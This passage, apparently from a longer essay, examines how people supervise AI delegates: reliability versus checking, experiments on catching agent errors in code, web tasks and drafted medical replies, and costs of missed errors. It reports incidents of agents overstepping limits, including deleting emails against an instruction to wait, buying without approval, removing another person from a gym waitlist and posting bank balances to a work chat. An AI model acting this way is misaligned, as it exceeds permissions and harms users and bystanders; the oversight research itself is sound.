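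A more reliable delegate can also let more errors through when the user knows exactly how often it is wrong, if she has to check each draft fully or not at all. Suppose a full check finds every error. In line with the figures from Lijo's test on AI reviewers, it takes her 27 minutes, and a missed error loses her 600. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, skipping the check loses 30 minutes per draft on average, so she should check, and no errors get through. If 4% are wrong, skipping it loses only 24 minutes, so she should stop checking, and every error gets through. Although she now passes on more errors, she is three minutes better off per draft.

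So a more reliable delegate can let more errors through even when the person using it has made no mistake. In a sense, this is true of most delegation. When a delegate is too unreliable to use, Ines does the shopping herself and none of its errors reach her. Once it is good enough to use, some do, but she is glad to have the afternoon free.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua formally models a similar choice. A worker can accept an AI's recommendation or make an effort that guarantees the right answer. The worker always makes the effort if the AI is useless and never needs to if it is perfect. In between, the worker sometimes accepts a wrong recommendation because it looks safe enough. Accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the AI improves, forming a U that mirrors the hump in Dodge's plan. Dell’Acqua concedes that the U depends on effort guaranteeing a right answer. If effort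 only made a right answer more likely, the curve would look more like a J, with accuracy highest when the AI is best.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell’Acqua then tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 job applications by the applicant's mathematical ability. The applications were based on data from an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave the recruiters an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time, or no AI, and told them how accurate theirs was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. These are the results for the other 32, adjusted for differences between recruiters:

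| AI right | Recruiters followed it | Final decisions right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent over a third less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed it much more often. Dell'Acqua had predicted this loss of effort, and it appeared even though everyone knew how good their AI was. But the 85% group's final decisions were only one percentage point worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.5). His claim that the better AI led to worse decisions rests mainly on a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were. The difference on that measure was borderline significant (p of 0.05 or 0.06).

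The paper doesn't report a catch rate, but it's possible to work one out because each decision was a yes or a no. A recruiter who follows the AI is right when the AI is right, and one who overrules it is right when the AI is wrong. This means that

share of decisions right − share that followed the AI = AI's error rate × (2d − 1)

For the 75% AI, the left side is 22.3 points and the error rate is 25%, so the catch rate is about 95%. For the 85% AI, the catch rate is about 52%. At face value, the AI's escaped errors rose from about 1% of all decisions to about 7%, which is clearly the strong form. But it's hard to believe that people who got only 72% of cases right on their own caught 95% of an AI's errors, especially since Dell'Acqua had told them its mistakes were on close calls. The inputs are rounded or adjusted averages, and Dell'Acqua may also have recorded "following" in some less obvious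 way, so the final accuracy is safer evidence.

It also includes a kind of harm that the arithmetic of escaped errors leaves out. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted everything it said. Instead they were right about 74% of the time, because they overruled so many correct recommendations. Review turned an error rate of 15% into one of 26%. To cover such cases, the formula needs another term:

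errors in the final work = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × r

where r is the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. With that term, final errors can exceed e. For Ines, r would count the times she cancels a correct dentist appointment because she misremembers the date. It's probably small for groceries, where she knows what she wants, but could be larger for flights or insurance.

Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to. He also notes that Dell'Acqua described the two AIs in different words as well as different numbers. One was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, the other as performing "well" and making "some." The recruiters may have been reacting to the wording.

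The remaining pattern shows no gain between 75% and 85% reliability, then a large gain for the nearly perfect AI. This is consistent with users checking less when the AI improves modestly, which cancels the benefit. It doesn't establish that a better AI makes outcomes worse, and it suggests that a delegate that is almost always right makes them better.

Other experiments also suggest that a more reliable delegate lets fewer errors through. In Bartlett and McCarley's signal-detection task, only the two more reliable aids improved people's judgements. In the flight simulation from the early 1990s, when the software's reliability was constant, people caught a similar share of its failures whether that reliability was high or low. The more reliable software failed less often, so fewer failures would have gone uncaught in total.

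A better AI could also do harm without making anyone lazier. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) consider people who weigh an AI's advice alongside their own evidence without realising how much the two overlap. Suppose Ines's delegate recommends a coffee because she has bought it four times. If she remembers those orders, the recommendation gives her no new evidence, and she counts them twice if she treats it as a second opinion.

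In their model, a person who fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap between its evidence and their own can become less accurate as the AI improves, if they already hold more than half of its evidence. The effect can be small. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone, and who already holds 90% of the AI's evidence, would fall to 83% with an AI that is right 70% of the time by itself. A considerably better AI would bring them back above 84%.

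People can also rely on an AI too little. Kong and colleagues found this in data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two older models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone did better than people using it. Giving its advice the best weight would have added about 2.6 points, compared with almost nothing for Llama. The recruiters also lost accuracy by giving a good AI too little weight. But people in these tests could form their own answer before deciding, which Ines seldom does when a reply has already gone out.

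### More tasks, higher stakes and repeated mistakes

The limit on escaped errors applies to their rate, so a user who delegates more can suffer more harm even if the rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an argument for limiting how much AI output people have to review, gives the example of an agency that approves applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

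Ines's delegate took 1,000 actions last year, and she missed 15 of its errors. Suppose that next year its error rate halves to 1%, she still catches 25% of its errors, and she gives it 3,000 actions. She would then miss about 22 or 23 errors. Whether she is worse off depends on what would have happened to the extra 2,000 tasks without the delegate. If she would have done them herself, she would have made mistakes too, perhaps more than the delegate. If they are replies she would never have sent, all of their errors are new.

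Some evidence suggests that confidence in an AI carries over from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with accuracy that differed between tasks. People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Their beliefs about its accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its output.

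They also adjusted their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted. If Ines adjusted as slowly, she would be slow to relax her checking as the delegate got better at groceries, which works against the strong form. But when she started using it to book travel, she would begin with some unearned confidence in it and be slow to lose that confidence. The participants worked with scripted answers in a single experiment, so months of real use might make the spillover weaker or stronger.

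The new tasks may also be more expensive to get wrong. Most people would try a delegate on groceries before they let it book a family holiday. If eight errors get past Ines next year instead of 15, but one is a $400 ticket for the wrong day, she could easily lose more money than she did on a year of wrong coffee and overpriced toothpaste. The delegate's average error rate would still look better, because hundreds of good grocery orders would outnumber the few bad trips.

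Errors can also repeat. For example, the delegate might wrongly conclude that Ines has switched to oat milk and add it to every weekly order. If she checks one order in ten at random, an average of nine wrong orders will arrive before she checks one. She can then fix all future orders with one correction, which she couldn't do if the mistakes were unrelated. But she has to correct the delegate's conclusion, not just delete the milk from that week's basket.

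*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls it contamination when an agent keeps wrong information and reuses it, and a cascade when one error influences several later ones. A dentist appointment entered on the 4th instead of the 14th could lead the delegate to move a lunch, turn down a meeting at the school and ask the neighbour to collect Ines's son. These count as four errors under the definition used here, though Ines might think of them as one.

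Many users can also be affected by the same mistake, because one company's model acts for all of them. If an update makes the model misread the dates on an airline's website, every user who books with that airline is at risk in the same week. Each user sees at most one or two bookings go wrong after a long run of good ones, and has little reason to suspect a pattern. The company could find the pattern by comparing complaints if enough users notice the wrong dates.

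## Whether users notice a delegate's errors when they do check

The production-line habit let more errors through as Ines's delegate improved, assuming she caught every error she looked at. In recent experiments, people checking an AI system's work often caught about half of its errors, and sometimes far fewer. None of these experiments involved a personal delegate. The most detailed one is about programming, so it applies to Ines only by analogy.

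### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write six short Python functions with a coding agent. Each function had to pass automatic checks before the participant could move on. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, so code could pass and still be wrong.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks.

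One of the silent defects was in a function that kept a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who tested it with a cancelled charge would see nothing wrong, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round and in 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Between the rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Ines never gets a report of the errors she missed, so the first-round figure is probably closer to her situation. The average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the charges task but only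 8% in the hardest one.

People who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. If Ines is like them, how sure she feels about a booking is almost no help in deciding whether to check it again.

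Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may make people feel they have been thorough.

Tasks in which participants fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Participants spent some of the extra time repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference does not mean that five more minutes of checking would have caught the other defects.

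### Checking the wrong thing

Few of the misses came from not checking at all. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 23 tasks, their extra checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they tested something the task actually required. These tests produced evidence of the defect 35 times, but participants didn't recognise it in five of those cases, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

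Participants recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31%, even though they did not check more often.

Ines makes a general check when she asks the delegate whether this week's order is all right. It would be more useful to ask whether it has used her sister's new address, but for that she has to think that the address could be wrong. People can also be busy with a delegate's work without examining it. Participants who fixed the silent defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, against 43% for those who missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and breathing, recorded by a watch, didn't distinguish the two groups.

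Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the view that people learn to supervise agents by using them, which is based largely on how often experienced users interrupt. But the study was too small to rule out a benefit, and it relied on people's own accounts of their experience. People who delegate all their coding may also get less practice at the programming skills that seemed to help.

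### How long a failure keeps people alert

A spoiled birthday delivery might make Ines careful again. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how long that effect lasts by comparing silent defects that came before a visible failure with those that came after.

Participants caught 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it, so seeing the failure had no apparent effect. The comparison is crude, though, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

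The timing seemed to matter more. Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after the visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. A single correct result appeared to be enough to make people less vigilant again.

Both samples are very small, and the 11 tasks came from only six people. Even if the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 1 in 11 would run from nearly zero to about 41%. The two groups' catches add up to 13, but the overall figure of 40% implies 14 out of 35. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

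The 9.1% is also much lower than the roughly 39% of silent defects that people caught before the failure, so the effect of the failure wearing off would not by itself explain it. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty (p = 0.02). They call the result suggestive, and it would be unwise to treat it as stronger evidence than that.

If the effect is real, noticing a failure does little to protect Ines. At an error rate of 2%, the action after the spoiled delivery has a one in 50 chance of being wrong, unless the two errors share a cause. If she stays alert for only one action, that action will nearly always be correct. Under the production-line plan, she would check every action until she had seen 50 correct ones in a row, but these results give some reason to doubt that people do this without a rule to follow.

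Ines might catch fewer errors on her errands than the participants did in programming, or she might catch more. They had written requirements to compare the code with and could run it as often as they liked, whereas she often has neither a specification nor a test. Two thirds of their tasks contained a defect, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. But the participants had little to lose, and one said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would have got more checking. Ines pays for her own wrong tickets, and she needs no training to read a grocery order.

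### Displays for checking an agent's work

A better display of what the agent did might help people who look for errors in the wrong place to find the right one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots.

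The first study used tasks similar to those a personal delegate does. Participants had the agent put a pizza in an online cart, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could watch, intervene and try again, but ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of those six participants noticed, and they didn't reach the correct answer either.

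Most participants got the pizza right. One added garlic puffs and fries, and the log listed three items in the cart when there were only two. The participant read the log and believed it. A user who checks a delegate only by reading its summaries can't catch errors in those summaries.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three designs. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a written explanation linked to screenshots, they recognised 52%. With a list of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, they recognised 65% but took longest. Each design came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

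When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan, such as looking up the staff directory on the official website, and still misread the page. A flowchart makes the plan look even more sensible.

The display in the third study combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full log, and linked each entry to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary log, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

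The published averages imply that, with the old display, participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) and rejected two correct ones. With the new display, they again recognised 13 wrong answers but rejected no correct ones. The whole gain of two judgements therefore came from fewer false alarms.

Participants did report more confidence with the new display when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 with the old one. The researchers suggest that green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. They had filled in the list from the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

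Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, got a more encouraging result with a display that lets people interact with the evidence. HANSEL picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one test task, the agent had looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user who noticed this could correct the location on the page and see the right listings.

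Fourteen people each checked eight answers from an agent, half of them wrong, and submitted what they thought was the correct answer. They used HANSEL for four and a conventional display with source links for the other four. When they submitted the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They were right 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL (67.9%) and 17 of 28 without (60.7%). Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without.

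Both displays saved time and made people more confident, but neither clearly helped them catch more errors. However, the studies were much too small to rule out a useful improvement. Researchers would need about 350 wrong answers for each display to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, while these studies had 24 and 28.

Faster checking is still useful, since fewer errors went uncaught in the flight-booking model when checking was easier. Participants in the experiments couldn't benefit this way because the researchers had told them to check everything. In ordinary use, the extra confidence could reduce this benefit. If a display makes Ines surer of the answers she wrongly accepts, she may decide that the next one doesn't need checking.

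HANSEL can also leave out the page that matters. It uses a language model to choose which pages to show, and in a test on 96 tasks it included 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. For some tasks, the agent answered from memory without visiting any page, so HANSEL had nothing to show, which is a useful warning.

### Physicians reviewing drafted replies

Answering messages, one of the jobs Ines delegated, is also part of a physician's work. In a simulated exercise, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 practising primary care physicians review and edit AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the 18 drafts contained a significant error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth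 mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error. Only one of the 20 corrected all four, and only five flagged the child's condition. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least a fifth edited it and still left the error in. As with the programmers, working on the text did not guarantee that they had checked the part containing the error.

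Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but these figures alone can't establish it. Physicians writing their own replies might also have missed some of the warning signs, so a fair test would compare the two groups. The physicians also knew that the patients were fictitious. Still, 90% of them said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

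The four studies measured different things, so the rates below are not strictly comparable, but they give a rough idea of how often people catch errors when they check.

| Study | What people checked | Share of outputs with an error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | Code with a silent defect | 67%, half of them silent | 28% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, second round | Code with a silent defect | 67%, half of them silent | 51% |
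| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers from a web agent | 50% | 54% with either display |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers from a web agent | 50% | 61% without HANSEL, 68% with it |
| Medical Economics on Biro and colleagues | Drafted replies to patients | 22% | At most 35% for each error |

These catch rates count against the strong form of the reliability paradox, which depends on the user starting out as a good checker. But they also mean that Ines would still miss about half of the errors even after checking everything.

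### Omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This doesn't support a general rule that omissions are harder to find than errors such as a wrong date, even though an omission leaves nothing in the delegate's output to look at.

This is likely because they had the patient's message to compare with the draft. If a parent describes a child's symptoms and the reply doesn't address them, a physician who reads both can notice the gap. Ines doesn't have that advantage with the school's form, because the delegate has filed the message that mentions it. Omissions may therefore be hard to find when the reviewer has to look for the source of the missing information.

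Sometimes users can only find a delegate's errors by repeating the task. On the recipe site in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, the agent often failed to scroll down to a section with more tuna appetisers. Its list looked fine, and a user would have to search the site to learn that it was incomplete. One participant in the third study said that individual facts could be checked, but not whether the search had been complete. In the HANSEL study, about a quarter of the successful checks with the conventional display began with the participant going straight to a browser to redo the task. This works, but it uses up the time that delegating was meant to save.

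Omissions seem to be common in the kind of writing people delegate. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that AI-drafted replies frequently left out follow-up questions in a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians. A polite answer to a neighbour can have the same fault if it doesn't ask which day she needs the key.

Ines could ask a second AI system to look for omissions, but current ones are bad at it. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for an AI reviewer on notes of medical consultations. Each reviewer had the full transcript and scored two versions of a note, one complete and one flawed. Depending on the design, reviewers gave the flawed version the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained something false, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it left something out. Guessing would be right 50% of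 the time.

The reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, instead of asking generally whether anything was missing. The more sensitive of two versions of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. If 20 notes in 1,000 had an omission, it would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 61 complete ones.

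A delegate could give its user a similar list every Friday, showing each request it had found in the week's mail and what it had done about it. Ines would then see "class trip form, due today: filed, no reply", and the omission would be as easy to spot as a wrong date. But a delegate that had mistaken the school's message for a newsletter might not recognise it as a request, and would then leave it off the list too.

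### Preference errors

All these studies involved errors that researchers could identify from a specification, a correct answer or medical knowledge. For a preference error, the only standard is what the user wants, and the user may not have decided that yet.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this happen. Some participants added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. Three of those working on the aquarium passes noticed that the price varied by day, and they wanted to use different figures, such as the average, the highest or the weekend price. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing and thought five was enough, though someone else might have considered the same list a failure.

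This causes a problem for defining an error as an action that the user would reject if fully informed. Suppose the delegate books Ines a pleasant hotel near the station, and she approves it and enjoys her stay. If she had seen a hotel by the lake at the same price, she would have rejected the first one. Under the definition, the booking was an error, but she could not have discovered that by checking the booking without also seeing the alternative.

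A preference error tends to look right even when the user's wishes are settled. The participants who accepted wrong answers because the process was reasonable could in principle have found a misread page or a faulty sum. The dark-roast order contains no such mistake, and an outside reviewer with Ines's complete order history would probably approve it.

Ines's case is the best argument that users can catch such errors. The physicians had to recognise a disease from a description, and the programmers had to work out what a piece of code would do with a refund. Ines only has to read the words "dark roast". If skill at the task helped the programmers, she has the most relevant skill, because nobody has more experience of her tastes. For familiar purchases, her catch rate could well be higher than any in the table.

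No study here measured whether users notice a delegate's errors about them when they check. Zhang and colleagues left out open-ended tasks that had no single verifiable answer, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used questions with right and wrong answers in the two studies that measured how well people spotted errors. Using verifiable tasks was a sensible way to get clear results, but it excluded the choices for which people would most want a delegate that knows them.

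People's knowledge of their own tastes also has limits. Survey respondents in the digital twin research repeated their answers only about 82% of the time, so Ines might reject a jacket on Monday that she would have kept on Thursday. She also can't use what she knows about her tastes unless the request includes the relevant details. She would spot the wrong coffee at a glance if the request said "dark roast, 1 kg", but she could easily approve the same order if it said "coffee, as usual, $14".

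The information a delegate shows its user therefore probably matters more for catching preference errors than for catching wrong dates. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One appreciated a note that the agent had assumed the most common breed of dog, because finding this in the ordinary log took a lot of reading. Others disagreed with the stated assumptions and would have changed them. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that, for choices such as restaurants, an agent could show the alternatives it considered and the points at which it chose between them.

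An agent makes far too many assumptions to list, and it can list only the ones it recognises as assumptions. For the coffee, though, one line would be enough: "dark roast, because you bought it four times last winter." Ines would remember at once that she had bought it for someone who was staying with her.

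## What missed errors cost in purchases, scheduling and messages

The harm from a missed error depends on how soon someone notices it, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it. If Ines overlooks the dark-roast coffee on her approval screen, she will find out when she makes a cup, but she may never learn that the delegate turned down a dinner invitation she would have accepted.

### Purchases

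Users who never read or approved an order still see the mistake when it is delivered. The wrong coffee, twice as much milk as they wanted or a jacket in the wrong size arrives within days.

People notice some purchasing errors only much later. PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent can accept a nonrefundable fare and add travel insurance without asking again, because both fit the budget. The traveller may learn about the fare only when she has to change her plans.

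Other errors go undiscovered, such as the delegate not showing a cheaper option. These are usually small, but they add up. If the delegate overpays by 3% on Ines's $62 weekly order, she loses about $97 a year and can't tell from what's in the bags.

A shopper can undo many purchases if she notices them in time. Amazon's shopping assistant can buy a product automatically once its price drops to a target. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* reported that customers had 24 hours to cancel such an order before it shipped. Amazon promotes the feature as a way to avoid repeatedly checking the price, so the purchase can happen when the customer isn't thinking about it. She then has to read the confirmation within 24 hours to cancel the order.

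A user can also lose the chance to approve a purchase without choosing to. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Annica Benning, who had used an agent from the start-up Instinct for about a month, asked it for alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned. The agent sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini. According to Benning, the agent sends an approval link for anything it charges to a credit card, and this purchase used store credit. She couldn't cancel the order and hoped to return it.

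Benning was still checking, but she relied on an approval step that didn't cover every way of paying. She found the error because the shop emailed her.

### Who retailers and banks expect to do the checking

Retailers have started to cover AI delegates in their terms. The US retailer Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), updated on 22 March, treat anything an approved agent does within its permissions as authorised by the customer. The customer is responsible for reviewing the agent's activity and promptly reporting anything outside those permissions. Target doesn't guarantee that an agent will act exactly as the customer intends, and advises customers to review their orders, account activity and settings regularly.

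Customers don't necessarily lose their money. Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, cites a Target spokesperson who said the normal return policy still applies. So Ines could send back a jacket in the wrong size if she noticed before the return period ended.

Walmart has a similar clause about its AI tools. According to an excerpt in ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, customers should "review and verify the Output" before they buy anything based on it. Companies write such terms to limit their liability, so neither retailer necessarily expects customers to check their orders every week. But under these terms, a customer who doesn't check has little basis for blaming the retailer.

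A customer whose shopping agent buys the wrong thing may not get help from her bank either. KSL, a Salt Lake City news outlet, reports that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others have warned customers to be careful about what they permit these agents to do. US rules let people challenge unauthorised card charges and certain billing errors, but a customer may have to pay if she authorised the agent and it misunderstood her. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares this to lending someone a credit card and getting the wrong thing back.

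Disputes are also hard to settle because each company sees only part of what happened. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents to keep records of what they do for users, but it wouldn't expressly require the three companies' records to be linked.

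American Express announced in an April 2026 press release that it would protect customers from charges caused by registered agents' errors. Its terms, in *The next generation of commerce*, say the protection will cover purchases that deviate from what the customer approved, but the customer must first try to return the item where possible. The protection may not apply where the customer's intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", and the terms give "best" as an example. The company describes this as a future offer. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that American Express' system for recording customers' instructions had no live integrations in October.

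Ines might have a claim under such a scheme if she approves "medium roast, 1 kg" and the delegate buys dark roast, but probably not if she approves "coffee, as usual". The scheme suits execution errors, where somebody can compare the order with the instruction, but the customer still bears the loss from most preference errors. She also has to notice the error before she can claim.

### Scheduling

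People usually notice a wrong booking by the time of the appointment, but that may be too late to fix it easily. If Ines sees on Monday that the delegate has booked two meetings for Thursday at 10:00, she can move one with a short message. If she finds out on Thursday at 10:00, somebody has already set aside an hour for a meeting she can't attend.

Benning's agent also booked her a dinner in New York despite having information that she had other plans that night. She noticed the clash when she read the agent's message about the booking. She had it cancel the table and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head, and the restaurant agreed. If she had skimmed past the message, she might not have found out about the booking until she was charged the fee.

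Another user in Mint's story, Shalini Dinesh, let Meta's agent Muse organise her son's 13th birthday party. Two of the invited children had the same first name, and the agent merged them and listed only one as coming. Dinesh double-checked the list and was able to correct it because she knew the children, which an outside reviewer would not.

Other scheduling errors create no calendar conflict that would reveal them. A delegate might tell a friend that Ines is busy on Saturday because of a tentative calendar entry she has forgotten. The friend asks someone else, and Ines spends a quiet Saturday unaware of the invitation. The delegate might also keep accepting 8:00 meetings because everyone is free then, while Ines assumes nobody could meet later.

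The cost often falls on people who had no say in using the delegate. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* relays an Australian report about a man called Andrew, who used Claude through the agent software OpenClaw to book a gym class. When he asked whether it could move him up the waiting list, it did so by removing someone ahead of him. He asked it to put the person back, and it replied that it couldn't.

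Andrew hadn't stopped checking, since he was talking with the agent and learned what it had done. However, he found out only after it had acted. The mistake did him no harm, but someone else lost the place and may never learn why.

### Messages

The recipient sees every message a delegate sends, but often has no reason to report a mistake. If a reply gets a fact wrong, the neighbour may write back to ask which key Ines means. If a reply is curt, the neighbour will probably conclude that Ines was curt, because it came from her address. An offensive tone or an unwanted refusal can therefore do her considerable harm without her ever finding out. She learns about the missed school form late, on the morning when the rest of the class gets on the coach.

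Nobody can reliably take back a message once someone has read it. Shane Mac, who runs a Nashville start-up, had used the agent Grok Bot since August "without issue", according to Mint. He had set up one agent with access to his bank accounts and another for his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Then an employee alerted him to a message in the team's chat listing his account balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring bills. The agent had confused chat groups with similar names.

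Mac had given the agent read-only access to his accounts, the first precaution on Kiplinger's list. An agent with read-only access can't spend money, but it can still tell people how much there is. He thought he had kept the personal and work agents separate, and nothing in the story suggests that he ever reviewed the messages before they went out. His case is therefore an example of someone trusting a setting, and we can't tell from it whether he was checking less than he used to. He found out quickly because an employee was willing to mention it.

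Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had a better-known accident with her inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. In screenshots described by Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent later wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval.

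Yue was still checking too, since she had asked to approve the plan and saw the deletions as they happened. She said she "got overconfident" after the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the session, and it lost her instruction in the process. Weeks of success on the test inbox were therefore poor evidence of how the agent would handle the real one.

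None of these cases clearly shows a person who checked less and less and then missed an error. They aren't a fair sample, though, because an error that nobody notices, such as a delegate wrongly declining an invitation, can't become a news story.

### Break-even rates for three errands

The table shows the break-even error rate for three of Ines's errands, calculated as for the flight booking. The times are illustrations, not measurements, and include money and trouble converted into minutes.

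| | Grocery reorder | Meeting | Message to an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 1 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Lost if she misses it | 30 min | 120 min | 1,200 min |
| Time to fix if she finds it | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Break-even error rate | 4% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Clean checks before stopping | 75 | 170 | 1,800 |
| Best checking time at a 2% error rate | none | 17 seconds | 5 minutes |

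If the delegate were wrong 2% of the time at every task, Ines should leave the groceries unchecked, glance at the meetings, and spend five minutes on each message to her employer. The message has a much lower break-even rate almost entirely because a bad one could lose her 20 hours. If she thought it would lose her only two, it would have the same break-even rate as a meeting.

The numbers of clean checks come from the rule of three, at 95% confidence. At one grocery order a week, 75 checks take almost a year and a half. If the delegate writes to her employer twice every working day, 1,800 checks take more than three and a half years. If she starts with no idea of the error rate and uses her average estimate instead of requiring 95% confidence, she needs only 24 checks for groceries and 56 for meetings, but still about 600 for messages.

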